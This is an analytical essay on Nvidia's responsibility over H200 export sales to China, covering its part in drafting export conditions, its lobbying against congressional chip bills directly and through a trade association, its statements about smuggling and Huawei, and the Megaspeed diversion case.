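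In the majority's account, around early 2026 Kessler sent Teter proposed security conditions for H200 sales. To help Kessler, Teter passed the conditions to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, then combined the edits they sent back into a single position. At Kessler's request, he then joined a call between US government agencies and told them what the Chinese companies wanted.

The majority's heading, that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions, goes further than the account below it. The committee did not publish the edits or report whether officials accepted any of them. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, took part in the questioning. The list of complaints about Teter that he put out the same evening, the Select Committee's *Moolenaar* (2026), does not mention the draft conditions. Nvidia's statement after the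 interview was about its new security safeguards, according to *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026), which includes no reply from the company about the draft conditions. Two weeks earlier, Nvidia had said that the licensing took more than half a year and came with "strict conditions".

Kessler had good reason to want some of this help. If a draft condition let American inspectors into Alibaba's data centres, for example, only Alibaba could tell him whether it would agree, and a condition that every buyer rejects amounts to a ban. Nvidia's engineers know better than any official what an H200 can do and how someone might hide one. Regulators in every industry ask companies such questions, and a company that answers them truthfully is not writing its own rules. It also counts in Teter's favour that, according to the majority, the agencies on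 the call knew whose position they were hearing.

But the conditions existed to restrain the companies that were editing them. Alibaba had reason to want them weak, and so did Nvidia, which wanted the sale. By combining four sets of comments into one position and presenting it himself, rather than just forwarding them, Teter came close to acting as the buyers' advocate. A lawyer may advocate for a customer, but Teter was also responsible for his own company's compliance, according to Huang. Teter told the lawmakers that it "really wasn't him", in the words of Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat.

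Whether help of this kind turns into rule-writing depends mostly on how well the official can judge it. An official with his own experts, and critics to warn him, can spot and reject a change that serves the company, but one who hears only from the seller and its customers may adopt their text without seeing what he has given up. Kessler had other departments on the call, which is a real safeguard if he listened to them. He had no outside critics, because BIS had published no draft. Nvidia, which had attacked the Diffusion Rule a year earlier as "drafted in secret", now had a part in drafting that was closed to nearly everyone else. It could have asked Kessler to publish the conditions. Short of that, Teter could have told the agencies which of the edits would make diversion easier. It is unclear from the committee's account whether he did.

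### Permission as a defence

Nvidia defends its H200 sales by saying they "were legal and authorized by BIS", as quoted by Inquisitr. This defence deserves some weight because officials have a mandate and intelligence reports that Nvidia lacks, and they can see what every chipmaker is sending to China. A company that described its product honestly and got permission from a careful regulator would have done most of what anyone could ask of it.

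The more a seller did to get permission, the weaker the defence becomes. A pharmacist who fills a doctor's prescription for a strong painkiller can normally rely on the doctor's judgment, but less so if he talked the doctor into writing it, and even less if the clinic gets a quarter of the price. Trump approved H200 sales after what The Information described as intense lobbying by Huang. Persuading an official who is free to refuse is not wrong, and Trump remains responsible for the decision, but Huang shares responsibility for what follows because he asked for the permission. AMD got the same terms after a much less visible campaign, so it has a somewhat better claim to have simply worked within rules set by others.

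Permission also reduces a supplier's responsibility only for what officials were able to judge. BIS knew that Tencent was a giant internet company with alleged military ties, and it decided that Tencent could have the chips. If that was a mistake, it was mainly the government's. But Nvidia's applications also named two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, calls fake companies and suspects of being fronts for smuggling. The New York Times found that they had empty offices and links to companies under sanctions. According to the committee, every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low". An applicant is supposed to know who will handle its goods, and BIS relies on it to find out. If Nvidia did not check these firms, or found problems and still rated the risk "low", the approval does not excuse it, because the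 approval rested partly on Nvidia's own assurance.

Teter confirmed that the Chinese buyers had asked Nvidia to use the two firms, according to the majority's summary. When members raised the reports of smuggling, he questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. The chips were going to China anyway, but BIS had approved only particular buyers and barred military use. Neither limit works if a chip sold to Tencent can end up with the Chinese army.

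A chipmaker with an export licence can still choose not to sell. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November 2026, while it still had permission. By then Beijing was turning most of the chips away and Congress was preparing to question Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, so the company gave up much less by stopping than it would have a year earlier.

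## Lobbying Congress, alone and through trade associations

Members of Congress have tried to write limits on chip exports into two successive defence bills, which would prevent the Commerce Department from relaxing them. In 2025 Nvidia opposed the attempt, and congressional leaders dropped it. In 2026 Nvidia and AMD lobbied against a stronger set of measures, which those leaders now intend to pass. Nvidia has also worked through the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), where its general counsel, Tim Teter, has long sat on the board. Nvidia's share of the blame therefore depends partly on how responsible a company is for lobbying in an association's name.

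### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their most powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or any other country under a US arms embargo. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren sponsored it, and the Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its defence bill. A company applying for a licence to export a chip to one of these countries would have had to certify that it had given American buyers the first chance to buy the chip, had no backlog of American orders, and was not offering the foreign buyer better terms.

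The Act's effect would have depended on supply. While American companies were waiting for a chip, its maker could not have truthfully signed the certificate, so the Act would have worked as a ban. Once supply caught up, it would have blocked very little. The Act made more sense as a way to protect the American lead in AI than as a security measure. In a shortage, every chip sold to a Chinese developer makes an American developer wait, but a chip helps a Chinese weapons laboratory just as much if American buyers got theirs first.

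China hawks, AI safety advocates, Microsoft and Amazon backed the bill, according to TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. Microsoft and Amazon are among Nvidia's largest customers and compete with Chinese cloud companies, so the bill would have given them earlier access to Nvidia's chips. Their support, like Nvidia's opposition, is therefore only weak evidence of whether the bill was good for security.

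Nvidia argued that the Act would restrict competition worldwide and was unnecessary, because the company would not deprive American customers. The second argument partly weakens Nvidia's case, since a company that already serves Americans first loses little by certifying that it does so. But the certificate could have caused trouble even for an honest seller, because a large cloud company could have kept chips from a Chinese rival by continually placing orders it did not need. Congress could have fixed this by counting only firm orders at the market price.

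The House and the Senate each write their own defence bill, and a small group of leaders then negotiates a single text. The leaders can drop a measure at that stage without a vote. By 3 December 2025 they had dropped the GAIN AI Act this way, so no member of Congress had to go on record against giving American buyers priority. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported the Act's removal on the day Huang was in Washington to see Trump and Republican senators.

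Nvidia had lobbied hard against the bill, but the White House had also lobbied against it, and White House opposition alone might have led a Republican Congress to drop it. The two causes are hard to separate because Nvidia had been lobbying the White House. The safest conclusion is that Nvidia helped defeat the bill and would have shared responsibility for the attempt even if the bill had passed.

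Opponents of the GAIN AI Act ended up with looser export limits than before. Senators were already preparing the SAFE Act, which would have put the existing limits on sales to China into law. But five days after the news about the GAIN AI Act, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 there.

The idea of putting Americans first survived as a licence condition. In January 2026 BIS required that H200 sales to China not delay American orders. In his testimony of December 2026, Huang listed among his principles that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Nvidia now accepts the priority it had called unnecessary, but it had resisted putting that priority in a statute, which the administration could not waive. A company can reasonably prefer a flexible rule, but it can also keep lobbying officials to relax one.

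### The measures of 2026

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put three export-control measures aimed at China into the next defence bill. Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, as Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, note. Supporters were pressing for at least four chip bills by November:

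| Bill | What it would do | Whose business it would affect most |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress more power over chip exports | Nvidia and AMD |
| Chip Security Act | make exporters check where their chips are | Nvidia and AMD |
| MATCH Act | press allies to restrict the sale and servicing of advanced chipmaking machines for China | toolmakers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron |
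| Remote Access Security Act | let the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips in other countries | cloud companies |

Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after the H200, and officials may still license the H200 for China case by case. The AI OVERWATCH Act would therefore keep the export limit roughly where Trump set it in December 2025.

Its other part would give Congress a say in licensing. The House version, which Brian Mast introduced that same month, copies the procedure for foreign arms sales. Officials would notify Congress before licensing a shipment of powerful chips, and Congress would have 30 days to block it by joint resolution. The president can veto such a resolution, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. The procedure would mainly bring delay and scrutiny, which matter even if Congress blocks nothing. Under it, Congress would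 have learned, before any chips could ship, that BIS meant to let Tencent buy 150,000 of them.

The Remote Access Security Act would address a gap in American export controls by letting officials regulate the rental of remote access to chips. The controls cover the movement of goods and technology, but no chip moves when a Chinese engineer logs in to a data centre in Malaysia. BIS's November rule therefore controls shipments to the data centre but does little about chips already there.

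### Private dinners and a change of mood

Huang declined to testify at the Senate Banking Committee's public hearing on AI on 11 June 2026. The following month he had a private dinner with Republican senators. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026), Warren asked whether he was lobbying the senators to kill the chip bills. There is nothing wrong with a chief executive having dinner with senators, but Huang chose a private setting over one where opponents could challenge what he said and the public could check it later.

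Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reported at the end of September that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the provisions, including the AI OVERWATCH Act. In late October, White House officials gave congressional staff their comments on the export measures, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s Next Headache*. The sequence was similar in 2025, when the White House helped defeat the GAIN AI Act at the same stage.

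Reports then emerged about Huang and Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. On 12 November the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a consensus was developing in Congress on limiting China's access to the chips. Reuters also reported that White House officials were discussing whether to push out Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By 24 November, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* was reporting talk of a veto-proof majority. Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican on the Banking Committee, predicted that even if Trump's pressure weakened Republican support, Warren and several Republicans would "put the screws to these people".

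The scandal reduced lawmakers' trust in Nvidia, though neither the chips nor the merits of the company's arguments about competition had changed since October. That loss of trust was some reason to legislate, because a control that leaves most decisions to officials and sellers is only as reliable as they are, and lawmakers had new reasons to doubt both. At the December hearing, Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, asked whether "supposedly American companies" could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix's transcript.

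On the day of the hearing, Scott gave congressional leaders the last approval they needed, according to Faisal. The package leaves out the Remote Access Security Act. Leaders expect to publish the final text within days, and both chambers must then vote on it. Trump may still object. Huang told the senators that Trump had phoned him twice during Huang's brief absence from Nvidia, according to Mollman and Feldman. But to stop the chip measures now, Trump would probably have to veto the whole defence bill.

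### Whose $10.5 million

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reported on 1 December that Teter had helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's sales to China. The sum is easy to mistake for Nvidia's own budget. American law requires companies and associations to report what they spend on federal lobbying, and the reports for 2025 account for about two-thirds of it:

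| Source of the money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2025 | $4.97 million |
| Semiconductor Industry Association, 2025 | $1.8 million |
| Not traced | about $3.7 million |
| CBS total | nearly $10.5 million |

The association's figure comes from *Brian Mast* (Turner, 2026), a short article based on the CBS investigation, and includes $250,000 for outside firms. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, compared the CBS total with the filings and could not find the remaining $3.7 million. It may be spending from another year, or money counted twice, because a company with its own lobbyists reports what it pays outside firms and those firms report the same fees as income. Until someone explains the difference, $6.8 million for 2025 is the figure to rely on, and Nvidia paid almost three-quarters of it. That figure still overstates spending on the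 China campaign, since both organisations also lobby on other matters.

Nvidia's lobbying spending grew quickly, and it reported nearly $1 million for a single quarter after officials restricted the H20, according to Zafar's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. Turner puts its lobbying staff at 34, up from 4 in 2022. That number presumably includes outside lobbyists, because the tracking service Legis1 once listed an in-house team of five, one of whom had previously lobbied for the SIA. A later registration added ten outside lobbyists, including a former chief of staff to the House Democratic leader and, apparently, Ed Royce, a former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (Legis1 marks his identity as presumed). Nvidia also hired Bruce Andrews, a former deputy commerce secretary, to run its government affairs. He reports to Teter, according to Cherney's *Nvidia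 hires veteran lobbyist Bruce Andrews to head government affairs*.

These are small sums for Nvidia, which now takes in $5 million about every six minutes. They also leave out much of the contact with officials that matters. Someone who spends less than a fifth of his working time on lobbying generally doesn't have to register as a lobbyist, so a chief executive can talk to the president and several senators without his name appearing in the filings. Three people told CBS that Teter spoke to senior officials, including Lutnick, several times a day. Few companies could buy that kind of access, and Nvidia has it largely because the American economy now depends on its chips.

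### How an association comes to hold a view

According to Turner, a former SIA official said Teter had co-opted the association to lobby against stricter controls, and a former official of another industry group said he had come to dominate it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the SIA "a very vocal advocate on loosening controls". Both former officials are anonymous and may have fallen out with Teter, and other members had their own reasons to want looser rules. But the claim is plausible given how trade associations usually work.

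In a typical association, the staff draft a position, committees of members comment on it, and the board approves it. Some members care about an issue much more than others. A company that makes chips for car brakes has almost nothing at stake in a bill on tracking AI chips, while Nvidia may have billions of dollars at stake. The brake-chip company will seldom risk Nvidia's goodwill by arguing about the bill, especially if it wants Nvidia's support next month on a tax credit. A board can therefore adopt a strong position that only a few members care much about.

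The result may not even reflect what most members think about the issue. Christian List and Philip Pettit show why in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose an association of three companies will support a tracking bill only if tracking would catch smugglers and would also be secure:

| | Would it catch smugglers? | Would it be secure? | Support the bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | yes | yes | yes |
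| Company B | yes | no | no |
| Company C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The association opposes the bill if its board votes on the bill directly, but supports it if the board votes on the two reasons and draws the conclusion from them. No company has changed its mind, so the association's position depends on its procedure as well as its members. List and Pettit argue that a group with a settled way of resolving such conflicts can be an agent in its own right, with views that can't be found by simply counting its members' views, and it can then be to blame for what it does.

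For List and Pettit, this does not excuse the members, though they may be tempted to say that the association did it. When a group is responsible, individuals can also be to blame for how they set it up, for their part in it as members, or for carrying out its decisions. The example also shows that a leading member who chooses which question the board votes on can decide the answer without persuading anyone.

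### What a member owes

Christopher Kutz addresses the members' responsibility in *Complicity* (2000), arguing that a person who intentionally takes part in a joint wrong is accountable for it even if his own part made no difference. He discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if any one of them had stayed away. If that excused each crew, nobody would be accountable for the fire.

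A company that provides 1% of the SIA's money paid for about $18,000 of the association's lobbying in 2025, and that $18,000 did not change the outcome of any vote in Congress. On Kutz's view, the company can still be accountable, because accountability depends on what it intended to take part in. A company that joined for the market statistics and doesn't know about the campaign against chip tracking has hardly taken part in that campaign. This is harder to claim once the company knows about the campaign and keeps paying dues.

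The OECD's *Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct* (2023) are useful for judging how responsible a company is for a harm. They are recommendations from governments, including the US government, and no court enforces them. Under the Guidelines, companies have a right to seek changes in the law, but since 2023 the recommendations have also included keeping their lobbying consistent with the Guidelines' standards. A company contributes to a harm if it causes or incentivises someone else to do it, or makes it easier for them to do so, though trivial contributions do not count. A company that has not contributed but is linked to the harm through a business relationship should use what influence it has to reduce it. The Guidelines cover human rights, so they apply more clearly to Chinese surveillance than to the balance of military power.

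Investors have written more specific rules for lobbying on climate policy. The *Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying* (2022), launched by a group of large investors, asks a company to publish a list of its associations, check whether each one's lobbying fits the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and disclose where it does not. The company should then press the association to change, and leave if it will not. Shell did something similar in 2019, when it reviewed 19 associations and left one, the American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, over climate policy.

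The climate standard does not transfer directly to chips, because chip policy has no agreed target like the 1.5°C goal that an association would depart from by opposing a control. Reasonable people disagree about whether selling the H200 to China makes the world more dangerous. A fairer benchmark is what the member company says in public. If a company tells senators that diversion is unacceptable while its association fights a bill against diversion, the company should explain how it reconciles the two positions.

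### A leading member and a passive one

Nvidia's *Public Policy Engagement* (2025), a one-page company policy, lists the SIA and TechNet among the associations Nvidia belongs to. It states that belonging to an association, or even sitting on its board, does not indicate that Nvidia agrees with the association "on any issue". That disclaimer is reasonable for most members on most issues. But the policy also requires the general counsel's approval before Nvidia lobbies a government or joins an association. If CBS is right that the general counsel also helped direct the association's lobbying, Nvidia is almost as responsible for that lobbying as for its own.

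In the dispute over chip tracking, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) was still calling the Chip Security Act's mandates "potentially infeasible" three months after Nvidia had presented its own location software. The association may have meant that smaller chipmakers would struggle, which could well be true. But Congress was mostly worried about Nvidia's chips, and the association's statement would have given a lawmaker a less accurate idea of what was possible than Nvidia could have.

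Whatever Nvidia thought of the bill, it had a responsibility to correct the association's claim. A leading member that lets its association make a doubtful claim it would not make itself benefits from the claim without having to defend it. Nvidia could easily have asked the association to drop the word "infeasible" and argue from cost or security instead. If the board refused, Nvidia could just as easily have said publicly that tracking was feasible for its own chips, while still opposing the mandate.

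The maker of brake chips has much less responsibility, because it did not shape the association's position, probably lacks the knowledge to judge it, and would lose help with taxes and standards if it left. It should read what the association says in its name, and ask questions when a serious newspaper or a member of Congress says the association has misled people. If the answers are poor, it should object inside the association and, if nothing changes, say publicly that it does not share the position. Resigning makes sense when the association keeps deceiving people, or when the disputed campaign has become a large part of the association's work. A company that does none of this bears some blame, though far less than a company that shaped the position.

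### Pooled expertise and limited control

Associations can make a good case for their lobbying. BIS has few staff to regulate a very complicated industry, so one well-informed comment from an association can be more useful to it than forty letters from companies. The SIA's point about chip repairs under the AI Diffusion Rule is an example. Associations also represent small companies that cannot afford a Washington office and would otherwise not be heard. An association can also moderate its members, because a position that AMD, Intel and a dozen others can accept is usually milder than what the angriest of them would write alone.

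A member cannot control every position its trade association takes. If companies had to resign whenever they disagreed, associations would shrink to the few companies with identical interests, and their statements would probably become more extreme. A member may fairly accept some positions it dislikes for the sake of the others, as voters do with a party.

Both points excuse a passive member more than a leading one. A member can plead limited control only as far as its control really is limited. And an association meant to pool its members' expertise should give the most weight to the member that knows the most, and Nvidia knew the most about the location of AI chips.

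Members of a trade association can also disagree in public without leaving it. Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act even though Nvidia, their most important chip supplier, opposed it and they badly needed its chips. They had a commercial reason, but they also showed that a company in this industry can take its own position on a chip bill and keep doing business with Nvidia. A company that stays silent because it fears Nvidia's displeasure has a better excuse than one that benefits from Nvidia's campaign, but outsiders can't tell which reason a company has.

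## What Nvidia said about smuggling and Chinese competition

Nvidia's lobbying relied partly on factual claims. Congress has little reason to track AI chips if nobody is smuggling them, and a ban on American sales achieves little if Huawei can supply Chinese buyers with chips that are as good. In 2025 Jensen Huang made strong public claims on both subjects. His claims about smuggling were untrue when he made them. His claims about Chinese competition were better founded, though he often left out facts that weakened them.

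### What a company owes when it speaks

A person lies by saying something he believes is false so that others will believe it. A company can also mislead people without saying anything false, like a dealer who says a car has never failed an inspection when it has never had one. The buyer still ends up with a false belief that the dealer intended.

An honest speaker can still be at fault for not checking what he says. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician William Clifford described a shipowner who suspects that his old ship is unsafe, talks himself out of his doubts without having it inspected, and sends it to sea full of emigrants. Clifford held that the owner's sincerity could not excuse him, because his evidence gave him no right to his belief. How much a speaker should check depends on the stakes and on how easily he can check. Nvidia's denials concerned national security,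 and the company had sales and inspection records that no reporter could see.

A speaker who learns that he was wrong should also correct himself while people are still relying on what he said.

These duties apply most directly to statements of fact, such as claims about whether anyone has smuggled chips. A forecast that turns out wrong may have been honest, but it is dishonest if the speaker doesn't expect it to come true or hides a strong reason to doubt it. An opinion, such as that Huawei is a formidable rival, is harder to call false, but it still implies that the speaker has some basis for it.

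### "No evidence of any AI chip diversion"

Huang made his best-known denial of smuggling in mid-May 2025, when he told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as quoted in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). He also argued that Nvidia's newest systems were too big to smuggle. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), but freight companies move heavier loads every day, and thieves have long shipped stolen cars overseas.

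Much evidence was already public when Huang spoke. In August 2024 the New York Times had described a $103 million sale to mainland China of servers containing more than 2,000 of Nvidia's best chips. That December, The Information reported that the Commerce Department had asked Nvidia to find out how its products were reaching China. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over the true destination of servers that its law minister valued at $390 million. None of this proved that a particular chip had reached China illegally, but Huang had made the much stronger claim that there was no evidence.

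In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026). The request may have arrived after Huang's remarks, in which case he had a reason to correct himself within days.

Huang may have meant only that nobody had shown him proof about the newest systems, or about the Gulf countries where he had just been promoting sales. Either claim would have been defensible, but he said "any". He may also not have known what his staff knew. For some purposes the law adds together what a company's employees know, as a federal appeals court did in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). But a statement is a lie only if the person making it knows it is false, so a company can avoid lying by letting its spokesman stay uninformed. The denial was false and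 at best careless, but nobody has yet shown that it was a lie.

The best-known estimate of the trade came out a month later in Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's (2025) *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Center for a New American Security. It estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000 chips, worth about $5 billion to $7 billion. The estimate draws on news reports and Grunewald and Fist's own analysis of the trade, so it depends heavily on their judgment about unreported sales. Grunewald also favours location checks, and a high estimate strengthens the case for them. But even the low end of the range is nearly five times the number of chips DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model.

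Prosecutors have since produced firmer evidence. The latest large case, in the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026), involves servers worth more than $300 million.

| Announced | Accused | Goods | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | two people behind a California company | tens of millions of dollars of chips | charged |
| November 2025 | four people in a Florida case | about 400 A100s delivered, and further attempts | charged |
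| December 2025 | Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner | at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | pleaded guilty |
| October 2026 | the owner of a California company | more than $300 million of servers | arrested and charged |

The guilty pleas prove the scheme existed, whereas an indictment is only an accusation. The pleas covered conduct between October 2024 and May 2025, so the scheme was running until about the time Huang said there was no evidence of one.

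Between Trump's return to office and November 2026, the government charged 17 people in six investigations over what the Department of Justice called billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. The four cases in the table total roughly half a billion dollars, so most of the alleged value must come from other cases. Some of it is probably in the March 2026 indictment of a co-founder of server maker Supermicro and two other men, announced in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

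Nvidia chose its words more carefully as smuggling cases accumulated. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically". Buyers evidently disagreed, since they were paying well above the list price. Nvidia's reply gave an opinion on whether using smuggled chips is worthwhile, but a hurried reader could mistake it for a denial that smuggling happens.

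That December The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia called the scheme described in the report "farfetched", and said it had seen no "substantiation" of it and followed up every tip. This was a much better answer, because it was limited to one allegation and to what Nvidia had seen. But prosecutors had announced the Hao Global pleas that same week, and a company that wanted the public to understand the problem would have acknowledged them.

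### How strong Nvidia said China was

Most of what Huang said about Chinese competition was opinion or forecast.

| Claim in 2025 | Kind | Evidence at the time | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: China is very close behind America in AI | opinion | strong open models from DeepSeek and others | fair |
| May: Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% | fact | analysts at Bernstein estimated 66% for 2024 and 54% for 2025 | roughly right |
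| July: China's military would not rely on American chips | forecast | Chinese military units had already bought some | poorly supported |
| October: Nvidia's share had fallen to zero | fact | about $50 million of H20 sales that quarter | nearly right, but misleading about the cause |
| November: China "is going to win the AI race" | forecast | American companies had the best models and far more chips | exaggerated |

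Huang was right to take Huawei seriously. In April 2025, Huawei introduced CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips. It performs about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with about 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwells. Huawei's system uses more than five times as many chips and roughly four times as much electricity, which is feasible in a country with plenty of power.

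Huawei could not make enough chips, however. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that it could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some outside analysts estimated up to four times as many, largely because Huawei had stockpiled parts that TSMC made before officials cut off the supply. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations compared total computing power instead of chip counts. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), he estimated that Huawei's output would equal about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4% in 2026. McGuire supports the controls and used to work on technology policy in the US government, so he is not neutral either, but his conclusion holds even if he underestimated Huawei's output by half.

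Huang described the quality of Huawei's best systems mostly accurately but didn't address quantity, which matters more for export policy. If China can make only a twentieth of what Nvidia makes, a few hundred thousand American chips are a large addition to its supply. On an earnings call on 28 May 2025, Huang said that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition strengthened them abroad. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, read the remark back to him at the December 2026 hearing, according to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). Huang's claim is a reasonable forecast over ten years, but a company that can't yet supply its home market is a limited threat abroad.

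Chinese developers' plans suggest that Huawei has not filled the gap. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release every six months. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects to take 12 months or more between major releases if it loses all access to overseas computing power.

Huang's claim that Nvidia's market share in China had fallen to zero was true of its licensed sales. He blamed American policy, but in the months before he spoke, Washington had allowed H20 sales and Beijing had discouraged Chinese companies from buying them. The claim also left out chips that Chinese developers were using but that didn't count as new licensed sales. They still had the chips they had bought before the controls, they rented others abroad, and some had smuggled ones.

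In November 2025, Huang told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race." Later that day he softened this, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind" and that America needed to race ahead. He probably meant the original forecast as a warning about what would happen if Washington and the states regulated too much. Revising it so quickly counts in his favour, since few people would have based policy on it by then.

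His reassurance about the Chinese military was much less careful. Asked on CNN in July 2025 whether American chips would help it, Huang said there was no need to worry, because an army would not depend on a rival's technology that might be cut off. The argument has some merit, since the Pentagon avoids Huawei equipment for the same reason, but an army could still use American chips to design weapons that don't contain them. *Silicon Twist* (2022), a Georgetown University study by Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, identified 97 AI chips in the Chinese military's published purchasing records, nearly all of them designed by American companies, including Nvidia. In January 2024, Reuters reported further purchases by Chinese military bodies.

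Huang later undercut the reassurance. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee majority, he told House investigators in December 2026 that he was not aware of the Chinese military using Nvidia chips and was not familiar with the military uses of the company's technology. If that was also true in July 2025, he had no basis for telling viewers not to worry. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* contrasts his earlier certainty on such matters with his answers to lawmakers.

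### Megaspeed

The best test of Nvidia's care over smuggling is Megaspeed, a customer it knew well. Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, founded the company in Singapore in 2023 to rent out computing power. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, and US and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether it smuggled some of them to China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia lawyer contradicts CEO, says former Megaspeed executive sought job*. Jensen Huang had a personal tie to Alice Huang that he did not disclose to Nvidia's board.

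Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*. Much of the story comes from press reports, or from politicians summarising testimony, so it helps to keep track of who established what:

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation of Megaspeed | official statement |
| May 2025 | investigators ask Nvidia for sales records | official statement |
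| June 2025 | Nvidia stops sales to Megaspeed | official statement and Nvidia |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean police inspect Megaspeed and interview Alice Huang | official statement |
| October 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, orders a block on sales | his testimony, as House Republicans summarised it |
| November 2025 | Megaspeed imports at least 17,544 GB300 chips | trade records that Bloomberg examined |
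| November 2026 | BIS blacklists Megaspeed over a risk of diversion | official decision |

Jensen Huang told the senators that he first met Alice Huang at a dinner for cloud customers in late 2023, and that almost all the executives there ran young companies. His point about the industry is fair, since most companies renting out AI chips were new. But Nvidia had very little time to vet a company that had existed for four days, and with no record to check, it had to rely on what it could learn about the owners and their plans.

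Megaspeed's ownership also mattered legally, because since October 2023 BIS has required licences for AI chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips end up. Gallego suggested at the hearing that Alice Huang's holding company had owned Megaspeed. According to Decoding Fox News, Jensen Huang replied that he had never heard of the holding company and that, as far as he recalled, Megaspeed was a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner. No court or agency has ruled on Gallego's allegation.

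### When Nvidia stopped selling

Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the government's timeline gives the same date. But according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee majority, Teter told House investigators that in October 2025 he directed the company to block sales. Both dates could be right if staff put Megaspeed on a list in June and Teter tightened the block later. If only the October date is right, Nvidia acted four months later than it claims, in the month the New York Times made the investigation public.

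The November 2025 imports are difficult to account for on either date. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg's reporting, puts the value of the 17,544 chips at about $787 million. They would fill more than 240 racks. Nvidia's spokesman said that Commerce had since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacements, but a delivery of that size is hard to explain as spare parts. Server makers may have shipped the chips under earlier orders. The committee majority reports that Teter indicated Nvidia may not have told the server makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia about a sales block. If that applied to the 2025 block, Megaspeed could have kept buying Nvidia's chips from those server makers.

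In mid-November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had turned up nothing out of place. According to the company, US officials had also answered, when it asked them, that it did not have to cut Megaspeed off. These statements implied that Nvidia was still supplying Megaspeed and had accounted for its chips. In December, Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it had found. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

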